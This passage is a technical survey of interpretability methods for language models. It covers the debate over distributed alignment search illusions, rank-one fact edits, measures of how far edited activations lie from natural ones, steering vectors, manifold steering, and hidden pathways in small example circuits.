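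They used DAS to look for a direction that carries the position of the names, once in the neuron activations of that MLP and once in the residual stream after layer 8. The base and source differed only in the order of the names, and a successful patch should make the model prefer the repeated name. They tested on names, objects, places and a sentence template that the search had not used. They mainly measured the percentage by which the patch reduced the logit difference between the correct and the repeated name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the repeated name on average.

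| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part that the name-copying heads use | 127.5% | 63.1% |
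| Its remaining part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Copying the whole MLP layer slightly helped the model, but copying one direction within it removed almost half of the logit difference. Removing the direction's disconnected part, which has no effect by itself, eliminated most of that effect and left 13.5%, because the connected part was only approximately dormant. The two parts were nearly equal in length (0.65 and 0.75), close to the even mixture that the theory predicts, and the disconnected part separated the two name orders much better than the connected part did.

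Another possible description of the same result is that the MLP contains two real signals that cancel each other. In the two-dimensional example, the output equals the projection on (1, 1)/√2 minus the projection on (1, −1)/√2, divided by √2. For the base, these contribute +0.5 and −0.5. A patch along v changes the first contribution to −0.5, so the output becomes −1. The arithmetic fits both descriptions, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

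Makelov and colleagues also ran DAS on the neurons of a second MLP with random weights. They left the real layer in place and added the change that the patch made to the random layer's output to the real layer's output. The direction they found reduced the logit difference even more than the original one. A random layer can't have learned to carry the position of a name, so finding such a direction is little evidence of what the real layer learned. It also seems unlikely that every unused MLP between two communicating heads contains a pair of strong signals that happen to cancel.

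The evidence for the residual-stream direction was much stronger. Makelov and colleagues compared it with a direction they had computed without DAS, the gradient of the difference in the name-copying heads' attention to the two names. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.04 for random vectors. Most of the effect remained after they removed the part of the direction that three of the name-copying heads cannot use. The heads known to produce the position signal also wrote to this direction.

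The check is less exact in the residual stream than in the MLP because no direction in the residual stream is disconnected from all later components. The paper therefore had to define "disconnected" using only those three heads. The learned direction also had a larger effect than copying the whole residual stream, which is a reason to be somewhat cautious about it.

"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" recommends running DAS on the residual stream because every update at a token position passes through it and so can't bypass the patch. This makes false confirmation less likely but does not rule it out. In the paper's own three-unit network, the hidden layer is the only route from input to output, yet patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 still gives a false confirmation.

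### Factual recall and rank-one edits

The second experiment used GPT-2 XL, a larger model, and pairs of facts such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. The conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), describes 40 pairs covering eight kinds of relation. For each pair and each layer tested, DAS searched the MLP neurons at the last token of the subject for a direction that would make the model give the other fact's answer, and often found one. The effect disappeared when only the connected part of the direction was patched, and patching the whole MLP layer hardly changed the logits.

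These patches are closely related to ROME, a method for editing facts from Meng and colleagues, who also developed causal tracing. ROME replaces a fact by making a rank-one edit to the output matrix of one MLP layer, changing it from W to W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. Both methods add a multiple of a fixed vector to the layer's output. For a neuron activation h, ROME adds (b · h)a, while a patch along v adds (v · h_source − v · h_base)Wv.

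In the two-dimensional example, W is the row (0, 1), and the patch changed the output on (1, 0) from 0 to −1. Setting a = −1 and b = (1, 0) changes W to (−1, 1), which also gives −1 on (1, 0). The edited weights use the first coordinate, which the original weights ignored. The edit succeeded even though the layer had stored nothing relevant, because the layer's input already distinguished this case from others.

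Makelov and colleagues proved that every one-direction patch on an MLP's neurons has a rank-one weight edit with the same effect at the patched token. Unlike the patch, the edit is permanent and applies at every token, but in their tests these differences had a negligible effect on the model's predictions.

In the other direction, they approximated ROME edits with interventions on a single direction. This worked well in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. They measured success by the rewrite score, which is 1 if the model becomes certain of the new answer and 0 if its probability does not change. Removing the disconnected part of the direction brought every score below 0.001.

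This may explain why Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that ROME can change a fact by editing layers that do not seem to store it. That is not a problem for someone who only wants the model to give a new answer, but a successful edit does not show that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion", using a geometric argument about the definition and a practical argument about the experiments.

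They define the illusion effect as the difference between patching along v and patching along its connected part, and apply it to the third unit of the three-unit network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the true carrier of x. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the connected part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base of 1 and a source of 5, patching the third unit gives 5. Patching with the connected part gives 1.8, only 20% of the change, so the intended explanation is an illusion by this standard.

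The 20% comes from the vector's length. The patching formula uses v twice, so the effect scales with the square of v's length, which is 0.2 for (0, 0.4, 0.2). Scaling the vector to length 1 gives an output of 5, which is the full effect. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that lengthening the vector would make the illusion effect larger, but here it removes the illusion effect entirely.

Makelov and colleagues' broader point still holds after this correction. The connected part of the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 lies along the same line, (0, 2, 1), so at length 1 it also gives 5 and passes. Without stretching, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, so it looks more genuine than the third unit. With or without stretching, the check fails to pick out the direction they consider real.

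It works in the two-dimensional example because the example leaves out the third unit. If the first two units are an MLP and the third is the residual stream that bypasses it, the connected part of v within the MLP is the second unit alone, and patching that unit has no effect at any length. The verdict therefore depends on where the researcher draws the boundary around a component. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this. They show that in a rotated basis, the illusory direction takes over the role of the third unit, and they defend the usual boundaries on the grounds that researchers have found attention heads and MLP layers to do different kinds of work.

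Wu and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same algebra. The network can be written as x − x + x, and replacing either of the positive terms changes the output to the new value. They regard these as two valid descriptions of one network. They also argue that natural activations will generally vary in null-space directions, so a faithful direction need not avoid the null space. That is correct, so a direction should be judged by how much of the effect depends on its disconnected part, not merely by whether it has one.

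Their claim that interchange interventions stay "by construction" among the activations that inputs can produce is too strong. It holds for whole-state patching at a single site, but patching along a direction can produce other activations, such as (0, −1) in the two-dimensional example. The same happens in the three-unit network. Natural activations there have the form (x, 0, x), but patching the third unit from input 5 into input 1 gives (1, 0, 5). Only a patch along (1, 0, 1)/√2 stays natural for every pair of inputs, and that patch copies the whole state.

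### Were the experiments a fair test of DAS?

In their practical argument, Wu and colleagues prefer to measure success by IIA, and the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure, which would mean that DAS gave the right answer about the MLP. They also show how the logit difference can mislead. If a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the model still chooses the same name.

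That example is far from the actual experiment. GPT-2's average logit difference was about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1 in favour of the correct name. Reducing this difference by 46.7% lowers the odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that several heads produce the position signal together, so one component could matter without flipping the answer alone.

Wu and colleagues' own experiments support them on this. They repeated the search on GPT-2 small and found an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP neurons, close to the original figures. But DAS scored 0% on every single attention head in layer 8, including heads 6 and 10, which earlier work had identified as sources of the position signal. Together, those two heads scored below 20%. Since heads that carry part of the signal can score 0%, a score of 4% doesn't rule out that the MLP carries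 some of it. The case against the MLP direction must rest on the whole-layer patch, the connected-part check and the random weights.

Their criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained on one pair of facts and scored on that same pair. A causal model that just returns the source's answer would fit, but it doesn't explain how GPT-2 XL stores facts. The search had many dimensions available and only one pair to fit, so its success was to be expected. The conference version says that the effect seems to be strongest when the search overfits a small data set. Overfitting does not explain the name-position experiment, where the test sentences were new, or the two-dimensional example, where the illusory direction works on every pair.

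Wu and colleagues also object to drawing causal conclusions from how widely activations spread along each part of a direction, because a strongly correlated activation may have no effect on the output. This objection is fair if a researcher uses the second check alone. In the MLP, however, W_out guarantees that the disconnected part has no effect by itself, and patching along the connected part directly tests whether that part affects the output.

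### What each side would accept

Wu and colleagues consider the main evidence to be a high IIA, on many pairs that the search did not use, for a causal model that makes informative predictions. In an earlier study of how Alpaca, an instruction-tuned language model, solves a simple reasoning task, they found IIAs of around 85% even on inputs unlike the training data. They consider a causal model with an IIA of 100% a faithful explanation under the tested interventions. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 in the three-unit network meets that standard, and they count it as one of several correct descriptions.

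Besides a correct final output, Makelov and colleagues want the effect to survive when the disconnected part of the direction is removed, and they want natural inputs to vary along the part that remains. They also want earlier components of the circuit to write to the direction, and later components that use the variable to be sensitive to it. Their residual-stream direction approximately met these conditions, but they could check this only because researchers had already worked out the circuit by hand. For most behaviours, nobody knows which heads to compare a new direction with.

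Geiger, the lead author of the DAS paper and a co-author of the reply, also became a co-author of the conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper. That version kept the word "illusion" and the advice to validate a subspace by more than its effect on the output. The remaining disagreement matters less for claims that a direction can control the output, which both sides can settle with held-out pairs. A researcher who claims that the model itself uses the direction also needs the internal checks, because the illusory direction in the three-unit network would easily pass a test on held-out pairs.

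## Measuring how far an edited activation lies from natural ones

Patching along a direction can put a model in a state that no input produces, as the patch to (0, −1) did. One way to detect this is to check the direction's disconnected part. Another is to measure how far the complete edited activation lies from activations that ordinary inputs produce. This measurement works for any kind of edit, and it matters even for patches that only copy values from real runs.

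### Why mixing natural activations can produce an unnatural one

In the disc example from Grant and colleagues, patching one coordinate moved an activation to √2 times the radius. For any source at (u₁, u₂) and base at (v₁, v₂), measured from the disc's centre, copying the source's first coordinate into the base puts the edited activation at a distance of

√(u₁² + v₂²)

from the centre. Neither coordinate can be larger than the radius, so √2 times the radius is the worst case.

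How often patching produces a point outside the natural activations depends on the shape they form. If they fill the disc evenly, about 9% of randomly chosen pairs give a point outside it. If they form a ring at the disc's edge, almost every patch gives a point off the ring. With a radius of 1, the earlier patch from (1, 0) into (0, 1) still gives (1, 1), and the reverse patch gives (0, 0), the empty centre.

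Grant and colleagues prove that the set of natural activations avoids this problem if and only if it contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take, as a rectangular grid of points does. If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. The proof builds an arbitrary combination one coordinate at a time, starting from a natural activation with the desired first value, then patching in the second value from another natural activation, and so on. If every patch stays inside the set, so does the finished combination.

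DAS patches in rotated coordinates, so the sides of the box would have to follow the learned directions. This would require the copied variable to vary independently of everything else in the activation. For example, changing a noun's number would be safe only if every noun had both a singular and a plural form. "Scissors" has no singular form, so making it singular may give an activation that no word produces.

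### Four distances

Researchers measure an edited activation's distance from a reference sample of natural activations x₁, …, xₙ, preferably drawn from the class that the edit should produce. Three measures are common for a single edited activation h′.

- Nearest-neighbour distance is the smallest value of ‖h′ − xᵢ‖ over the sample.
- Mahalanobis distance is √((h′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h′ − μ)), where μ is the mean of the sample and Σ its covariance matrix. It counts a step as large if natural activations rarely vary in that direction.
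- The local-PCA residual uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. At each xᵢ, Grant and colleagues apply PCA to its nearest neighbours and keep enough directions to explain 95% of their variance. With Pᵢ as the projection onto those directions, the residual is the smallest value of ‖(I − Pᵢ)(h′ − xᵢ)‖ over the sample.

On a densely sampled ring of radius 1, they give these values:

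| Measure | Any point on the ring | (1, 1) | Centre (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0 | 0.41 | 1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.41 | 2 | 0 |
| Local-PCA residual | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Mahalanobis distance uses only the mean and covariance of the natural activations, so it ranks the centre of the ring as the most typical point. The local-PCA residual is 0 at (1, 1) because the tangent to the ring at (1, 0) passes through that point. The residual would be 0.41 if it used only the tangent at the nearest reference point.

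Nearest-neighbour distance gets both points right here, but it works less well in high dimensions. Suppose an activation has 768 coordinates that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Two natural activations are then typically about 39 apart, while each is only about 28 from the mean. A mean-ablated activation would therefore be closer to natural activations than natural activations are to one another, even if no input ever produces it. Real activations vary in fewer directions than this, but any edit that shrinks an activation toward the mean can still make its distance misleadingly small. A distance far below the typical distance between natural activations can therefore also be a sign that an edited activation is unnatural.

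Mahalanobis distance is most useful when natural coordinates vary together. Suppose two coordinates each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.5 and 6.7. The covariance matrix Σ is difficult to estimate, however. With 300 prompts and 768 coordinates, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the researcher has to reduce the number of dimensions or add an assumption about the unobserved directions.

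The fourth measure, earth mover's distance, compares two groups of activations. If both groups contain n vectors, it pairs each edited activation h′ᵢ with a different natural one so that the total distance is as small as possible:

EMD = (1/n) × the minimum over all pairings of Σᵢ ‖h′ᵢ − x_pair(i)‖

Because this distance is an average, it can be small even when a few edited activations are far from natural ones. If 99 of 100 edited activations match natural ones exactly and the last is 10 away, the distance is only 0.1. The distance also doesn't depend on which sentence each activation belongs to. Resample ablation would score close to a perfect match because it copies natural activations, even when it puts a singular signal into a sentence with the plural subject "keys".

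### The natural-to-natural baseline

Each of these measures needs its own baseline, computed between two natural samples of the same sizes as the edited and natural samples being compared. Sample size matters because adding reference points can only reduce the distance to the nearest one. For Mahalanobis distance, the baseline should exclude the activations used to estimate μ and Σ, since those will look too typical.

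For each edited activation, Grant and colleagues find the natural activation that the edit was supposed to imitate. They compare these natural activations with the reference sample to get a baseline. Matching the inputs this way keeps the baseline from differing merely because it contains other topics or sentence structures.

Another useful measure is the percentage of edited activations whose distance exceeds, for example, the 99th percentile of natural distances. By definition, about 1% of natural activations exceed it. If 20% of edited activations do, the edit often produces unnatural activations, even if the two average distances are close.

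### Three common interventions against the baseline

Grant and colleagues used earth mover's distance to show that three common methods exceed this baseline.

The first intervention tested was mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between two class means to an activation. The test replicated an experiment by Feng and Steinhardt on how language models track which attribute belongs to which entity, using 100 contexts and four token positions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Adding a constant vector moves the mean of one class to the mean of the other but preserves the first class's spread. For example, if singular activations are at 0 and 2 on some coordinate and plural ones are at 4 and 8, the means differ by 5. The edit moves the singular activations to 5 and 7, which have the correct mean of 6, but plural subjects produce neither value.

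The second was reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE has an encoder E that turns an activation into a long list of features, most of them zero, and a decoder D that rebuilds the activation from that list:

h′ = D(E(h))

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to edit individual features. But SAE reconstruction is imperfect, so replacing an activation h with its reconstruction h′ is an intervention even before anyone edits a feature. On 2,000 vectors from layer 25 of the same Llama model, this replacement alone produced divergence. A researcher who edits a feature should therefore compare the result with the unedited reconstruction as well as the original run. She can also add the reconstruction error, h − h′, back to the edited vector, so that it differs from the natural activation only by the feature edit.

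The third was Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to copy. Grant and colleagues used 1,000 edited vectors from an earlier experiment on a seven-billion-parameter model. The method had achieved high accuracy in that experiment, but this did not guarantee that the edited activations were natural.

This is good evidence that divergence happens with standard methods, but it does not show which method is worst, because the models, layers and tasks differed. The distance is also an imperfect guide. For mean-difference patching, Grant and colleagues plotted layer 10 because it had the lowest earth mover's distance, but they note that this measure did not always match how separate the two groups looked in the plots.

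### The size of a steering vector

An edit can be unnatural because it points in an unusual direction or because it is too long. Length deserves its own measurement in steering, where researchers multiply a vector by a coefficient and often choose whichever coefficient works best.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared the length of steering vectors with the size of the natural changes in activations that result from changing the prompt. They gave each model ten worked examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word. In a second version of each prompt, they shuffled the translations so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. The natural change is the difference between the two versions' activations at the last token.

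The steering vectors were function vectors, which average the outputs of a few important attention heads over correct prompts. Adding this vector to a shuffled prompt should restore the behaviour that the correct prompt produces. At the strengths that worked best in calibration, the vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen2.5-7B and 26 times as long in Llama-3.1-8B.

Shih and colleagues tested whether steering recreates the natural activation by copying the last token's activation from the correct prompt into the shuffled prompt, at the layer where they had added the steering vector. For reference, they also copied the correct prompt's activations at that layer and every later one, which made the models choose the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The table gives each intervention's effect on the log-probability margin between the right answer and an alternative,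 as a percentage of this reference effect.

| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, full length | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Steering vector, natural length | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Transplant at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Natural change, stretched to full length | 61.2% | −10.1% |
| Another task's steering vector, full length | 66.5% | −2.8% |
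| Random direction, full length | 17.5% | −31.6% |

The transplanted activation is exactly what the correct prompt produces at that site, yet it had almost no effect. The steering vector must therefore work in some way other than restoring that activation. In Llama, the vector's direction still mattered, since other vectors of the same length did not help. In Qwen, another task's vector worked slightly better than the intended one, so successful steering there is weak evidence of what the vector represents.

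The weak effect at natural length does not show that the long vector switches on something new. If the effect were proportional to length, shrinking the Qwen vector by a factor of 77 would reduce the effect from 54.4% to 0.7%, which is what Shih and colleagues measured. For Llama, the same calculation gives 3.2%, within the reported uncertainty of −0.2% to 3.5%.

The ratios of 77 and 26 also depend on what counts as a natural change. The correct and shuffled prompts contain the same words and end with the same query, so their final activations may be unusually similar. Activations from unrelated sentences could differ by much more. The steering vectors are much longer than the change they are meant to imitate, but the ratios do not measure how far the edited activation lies from all natural ones. Shih and colleagues use the word "unnatural" only for the matched comparison. They also tested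 only one task and layer per model, selected because steering worked well there.

Later layers might still turn an oversized vector into a natural representation of the task. To check, Shih and colleagues added the vector and then subtracted it at a later layer. In all fourteen cases, across four tasks, subtracting it removed the task-specific effect unless they did so late in the network. The models had apparently not converted the vector into a separate signal early on.

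An edit on the scale of natural differences can work at a suitable site. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned another Qwen model to write out each intermediate state of a puzzle. They edited one state by adding the difference between the mean activations for two states, restricted to 16 directions, which cannot make the difference longer. In two versions of the puzzle, the model's next step followed the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases. A function vector for the first version reached 64%, but its change to the activation was 2.2 times as long and mostly outside those 16 directions.

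### Penalising distance while learning the edit

If DAS chooses a direction only by its effect on the output, nothing discourages it from producing unnatural activations. Grant and colleagues add a penalty called the counterfactual latent (CL) loss. For each edit, the causal model specifies the variable values that the edited activation should encode. The researcher finds natural activations with those values and averages them to get a target, h_CL. The penalty is

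L_CL = ½ ‖h′ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(h′, h_CL)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is highest when the two vectors point the same way. The search then minimises the usual DAS loss plus ε times this penalty.

In the Boundless DAS experiment, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering IIA. The main difficulty was finding targets. Because the task used continuous values, the existing data contained few natural examples with the required combinations, so Grant and colleagues had to generate new inputs.

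They also tested the penalty on artificial activations with two meaningful coordinates and 16 coordinates of noise. The meaningful coordinates formed a two-by-five grid, with one class at each point, and a small network learned to identify the class. They ran one DAS search using only the network's output and another using only the penalty, applied separately to each variable's subspace. The earth mover's distance along the two meaningful coordinates was 0.032 for the first search and 0.007 for the second, while IIA was 99.7% and 99.9%. Some of the gap in distance may come from how they selected the results, since they kept the solution with the highest IIA from the first search and the one with the lowest earth mover's distance from the second.

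To test transfer, Grant and colleagues divided eight of the classes into a tightly spaced group and a widely spaced group, learned the edit on one and tested it on the other. The penalty increased IIA on the held-out group. Across 30 training runs, the earth mover's distance during training accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on that group.

The effect was small, however. With a regression slope of −0.34, reducing the distance by 0.025, the gap between the two searches above, would correspond to an increase in IIA of less than one percentage point. The 30 runs used three different combinations of losses, so the correlation could reflect something else that the penalty changes. The task was also artificial.

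The penalty's target is an average, which can itself be unlike any natural activation. On the ring, the average of several natural activations lies inside the ring, where there are no natural activations. The penalty also pulls all edits with the same intended values toward one point, even though natural activations with those values vary. Even when the penalty is low, researchers should still measure how far the edited activation is from individual natural ones.

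### Following a curve through natural activations

Some variables have many ordered values, and their activations may form a curve. Suppose the seven days of the week lie evenly spaced on a ring of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday is only 0.22 from the centre, far from any day. The shorter path along the ring passes through Wednesday and Thursday instead.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found such a loop in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations in layer 28 for all questions with the same answer. After using PCA to reduce the activations to 64 dimensions, they fitted a smooth curve s through the averages. If h₀ and h₁ are the start and end activations, and u₀ and u₁ their positions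 along the curve, the two ways to steer are

straight line: h′(t) = (1 − t) h₀ + t h₁

fitted curve: h′(t) = s((1 − t) u₀ + t u₁)

where t goes from 0 to 1. Following the curve is called manifold steering. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation at 50 points along each path and recorded the model's output. With the curve, the probability moved through the days in order. With the straight line, it jumped between days that are not adjacent.

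To score the paths, they fitted a second curve through the model's natural output distributions and measured how far the steered model's outputs were from it. Lower scores are better, but scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Straight line | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

They also worked in the opposite direction, searching for activations that make the outputs follow their natural curve. The resulting path fit the activation curve better than the straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 versus 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 versus 0.24 for ages. The resemblance is informative because the search did not target the activation curve. But the search was restricted to the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most, which made a natural-looking path easier to find.

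Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found that steering activations in a straight line can change a property the researcher meant to preserve. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and after about 100 numbers its predictions closely matched that distribution. They tried to move the predictions from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Steering in a straight line toward the activations for a mean of 700 reached a mean of 500, but the predictions became much more spread out. Following a curve fitted to the activations kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

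To fit the curve for manifold steering, the researcher must know the variable's values and how they are related. Varying two properties at once may require a joint surface rather than two separate curves. In Sarfati and colleagues' experiment, adding the curve for the mean to the curve for the standard deviation did not reproduce the activations for both together. The intervention also replaces an activation with a point on a curve through averages, which can discard other information about the prompt.

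Most of the evidence comes from variables that the model gives as its answer, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave intermediate variables to future work. The method offers little for grammatical number, because no natural values lie between singular and plural for a path to pass through.

### Projecting an edit back with a generative model

A generative model of activations could correct edits without a curve for each variable. It learns p(h), an estimate of how likely each activation is on natural inputs. One way to use it is to replace the edited activation h′ with the h that minimises

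‖h − h′‖² − λ log p(h)

The first term keeps the result close to the intended edit, the second favours likely activations, and λ sets the balance between them. Sarfati and colleagues mention 2026 work by Luo and colleagues that projects activations onto a learned data manifold.

The same density can guide a whole path. Wurgaft and colleagues propose measuring a path so that each small step of length d counts as

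d / √(α p(h) + β)

where α and β are positive constants. With α = 1 and β = 0.01, a step costs about 1 times its length where p(h) is 1, but 10 times its length where p(h) is close to 0. The shortest path by this measure goes around empty regions. Their experiments with fitted curves support the idea only indirectly, because the curves take the place of a full density model.

Projecting an edited activation onto the nearest likely one can undo the edit. Suppose singular activations lie near 0 on some coordinate and plural ones near 10, and a weak edit moves a singular activation to 4. Projection would move it back toward 0. The verb would stay singular, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model does not use grammatical number. Projecting only onto plural activations would avoid this, but would again require labels to identify them.

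The result of a projection also depends on how natural activations are defined. Grant and colleagues suggest projecting onto the convex hull of a class, which contains its natural activations and every weighted average of them. In a small network they built, class A has two natural activations, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Their projection moves an edited activation to the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the edit no longer changes the network's output to A. They take this as confirmation that the original effect came from divergence. But the midpoint is not a natural activation of class A either, and the network classifies both natural activations as A, so the projection could equally have caused the failure.

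A useful control is to project unedited activations and measure how much the output changes. A generative model needs a large sample of activations from the chosen site, and it may replace rare but natural activations with more common ones.

### Small distances and unnatural computations

Minimising distance reduces the risk that an edit activates hidden pathways but does not eliminate it, as Grant and colleagues state. This is partly because a model can be very sensitive to a direction in which natural activations hardly vary. Suppose 767 coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and the last has a standard deviation of 0.01. An edit that moves the last coordinate by 0.5 adds only about 0.003 to a typical distance of 39 between activations, but it shifts that coordinate by 50 standard deviations, and a later neuron may respond strongly. Mahalanobis distance would detect this change unless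 the researcher had already used PCA to discard low-variance directions.

These measures also cover only one site at a time, so they can miss unnatural combinations across sites. In the transplant test, the copied activation was at distance zero from a natural one, but the other positions still held activations from the shuffled prompt. A later attention head would therefore receive a combination that neither prompt produces. Measuring several sites together would help, but each added site adds dimensions and so increases the number of natural examples needed.

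Large distances are also ambiguous, because some divergence is harmless. To find out whether an edit works through a natural computation, researchers have to examine how the rest of the network responds to it.

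## Testing whether an intervention works through a computation the model never uses

When an intervention makes activations diverge from those the model produces on natural inputs, this undermines a claim about the model's natural mechanism only if the divergence helps produce the effect. A researcher can test for this by tracing the edit through the later layers and checking whether the units that carry it behave as they do on natural inputs.

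### When divergence is harmless

Some divergence has no effect at all, such as a stray component in the null space of the next weight matrix W. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to everything that happens after the edit. If f is the rest of the network, the behavioural null space at an activation h contains every vector v for which

f(h + v) = f(h)

A researcher can compute the null space of W from the weights, but the behavioural null space is harder to establish because she can only compare outputs on the inputs she tries.

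Divergence can also be harmless if the network uses a quantity only coarsely. Suppose one coordinate is about 1 in short sentences and about 5 in long ones, a second coordinate tracks sentence length, and later layers respond only to the sign of the first. Copying the first coordinate from a short sentence into a long one creates a pair of values that never occur together, but the output stays the same because the sign is still positive.

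Even null-space divergence can matter, because whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim. Grant and colleagues point out in their conference slides that divergence may be harmless for claims about a whole computation but harmful for claims about its parts.

For example, let W have the rows (1, −1) and (2, −2), and let v be (1, 1). Then Wv = (0, 0), so adding v leaves the layer's output unchanged. But the first coordinate now contributes an extra 1 and 2 to the two outputs, and the second coordinate cancels them. A researcher who measured each coordinate's contribution after adding v would get the wrong numbers for natural inputs.

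### A circuit with an idle unit

Grant and colleagues demonstrate a hidden pathway in a circuit small enough to check by hand. It takes an activation h with four coordinates and computes three hidden units:

first unit = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

second unit = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

third unit = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and the circuit outputs "class A" if the score is positive. Each class has two natural activations. To change an activation from class B to class A, the researcher adds the difference between the class means. The mean of class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the mean of class B is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

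| Activation | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited (0, 0, 1, 0): (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited (0, 0, 1, 1): (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

After the edit to (0, 0, 1, 0), the first unit receives 0.375 + 0.125 − 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 and the second receives 0, so both stay off. The third receives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The circuit outputs "class A" with a score that a natural class A activation also produces, but the whole score comes from the third unit, which no natural activation switches on.

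Grant and colleagues' conclusion that the edit crosses the decision boundary only through this hidden pathway is true of the first edited activation but not the second. The second gets its score from the first unit, which takes a value that also occurs in class A.

The second edit is still suspect. Its first two coordinates contribute 0.5 to the first unit, which the −0.5 cancels. All of the 0.25 score therefore comes from the fourth coordinate, which is always 0 in class A and still holds half of its class B value. The edit works because it removed only part of class B's signal. Grant and colleagues recommend checking which ReLU units an intervention switches on, which would catch the first edit but miss the second.

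### Dormant behavioural changes

A hidden pathway can also change behaviour that nobody tested. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with a final layer that chooses between answers A, B and C and also receives a value c from the context. The scores are

A = first unit + second unit + 0.5 × third unit

B = 0.25

C = third unit + c − 1

and a tie goes to the answer listed first. After the edit to (0, 0, 1, 0), only the third unit is active, at 0.5, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. If c is 0.5, C scores 0 and the circuit answers A, as the researcher intended. If c is 0.9, C scores 0.4 and the circuit answers C.

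None of the four natural activations would give C in that context, because without the third unit, C wins only if c is above 1.25. A researcher who tested only contexts with c below 0.75 would see a successful edit and no side effect. Ruling out such side effects would require testing every context, which Grant and colleagues consider infeasible. They recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting any divergence outside the null space.

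### Testing the unnatural part separately

Grant and colleagues also propose a way to classify divergence. The researcher finds the natural activations of the intended class that are nearest to the edited activation. She then projects the edited activation onto the main directions in which these neighbors vary. The part that the projection removes is the divergence vector v. She adds v to a set of natural activations and measures the largest change in the output. If that change exceeds a chosen tolerance, she classifies the divergence as harmful.

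In the circuit, the two class A activations differ only along (1, −1, 0, 0). Projecting the first edited activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and leaves the divergence vector v = (0, 0, 0, −0.5). Adding v to the class A activation (0, 1, 1, 0) switches on the third unit and raises the score from 0.5 to 1, so the divergence counts as harmful. The second edit's divergence also counts as harmful, because adding its vector, (0, 0, 0, 0.5), to (1, 0, 1, 0) raises the score from 0.25 to 0.5.

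However, adding the first divergence vector to either class B activation changes nothing. If the researcher had tested only class B activations, she would have classified that divergence as harmless. Grant and colleagues warn that the procedure is only approximate, especially when dormant changes are possible, and say they have no reliable way to classify harmful divergence.

### Planting hidden pathways in language models

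To evaluate a classifier of this kind, researchers need interventions whose true mechanism they know. In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which interventions worked through a hidden pathway, so Liu and Chen (2026), in the September preprint *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, add hidden pathways to pretrained models.

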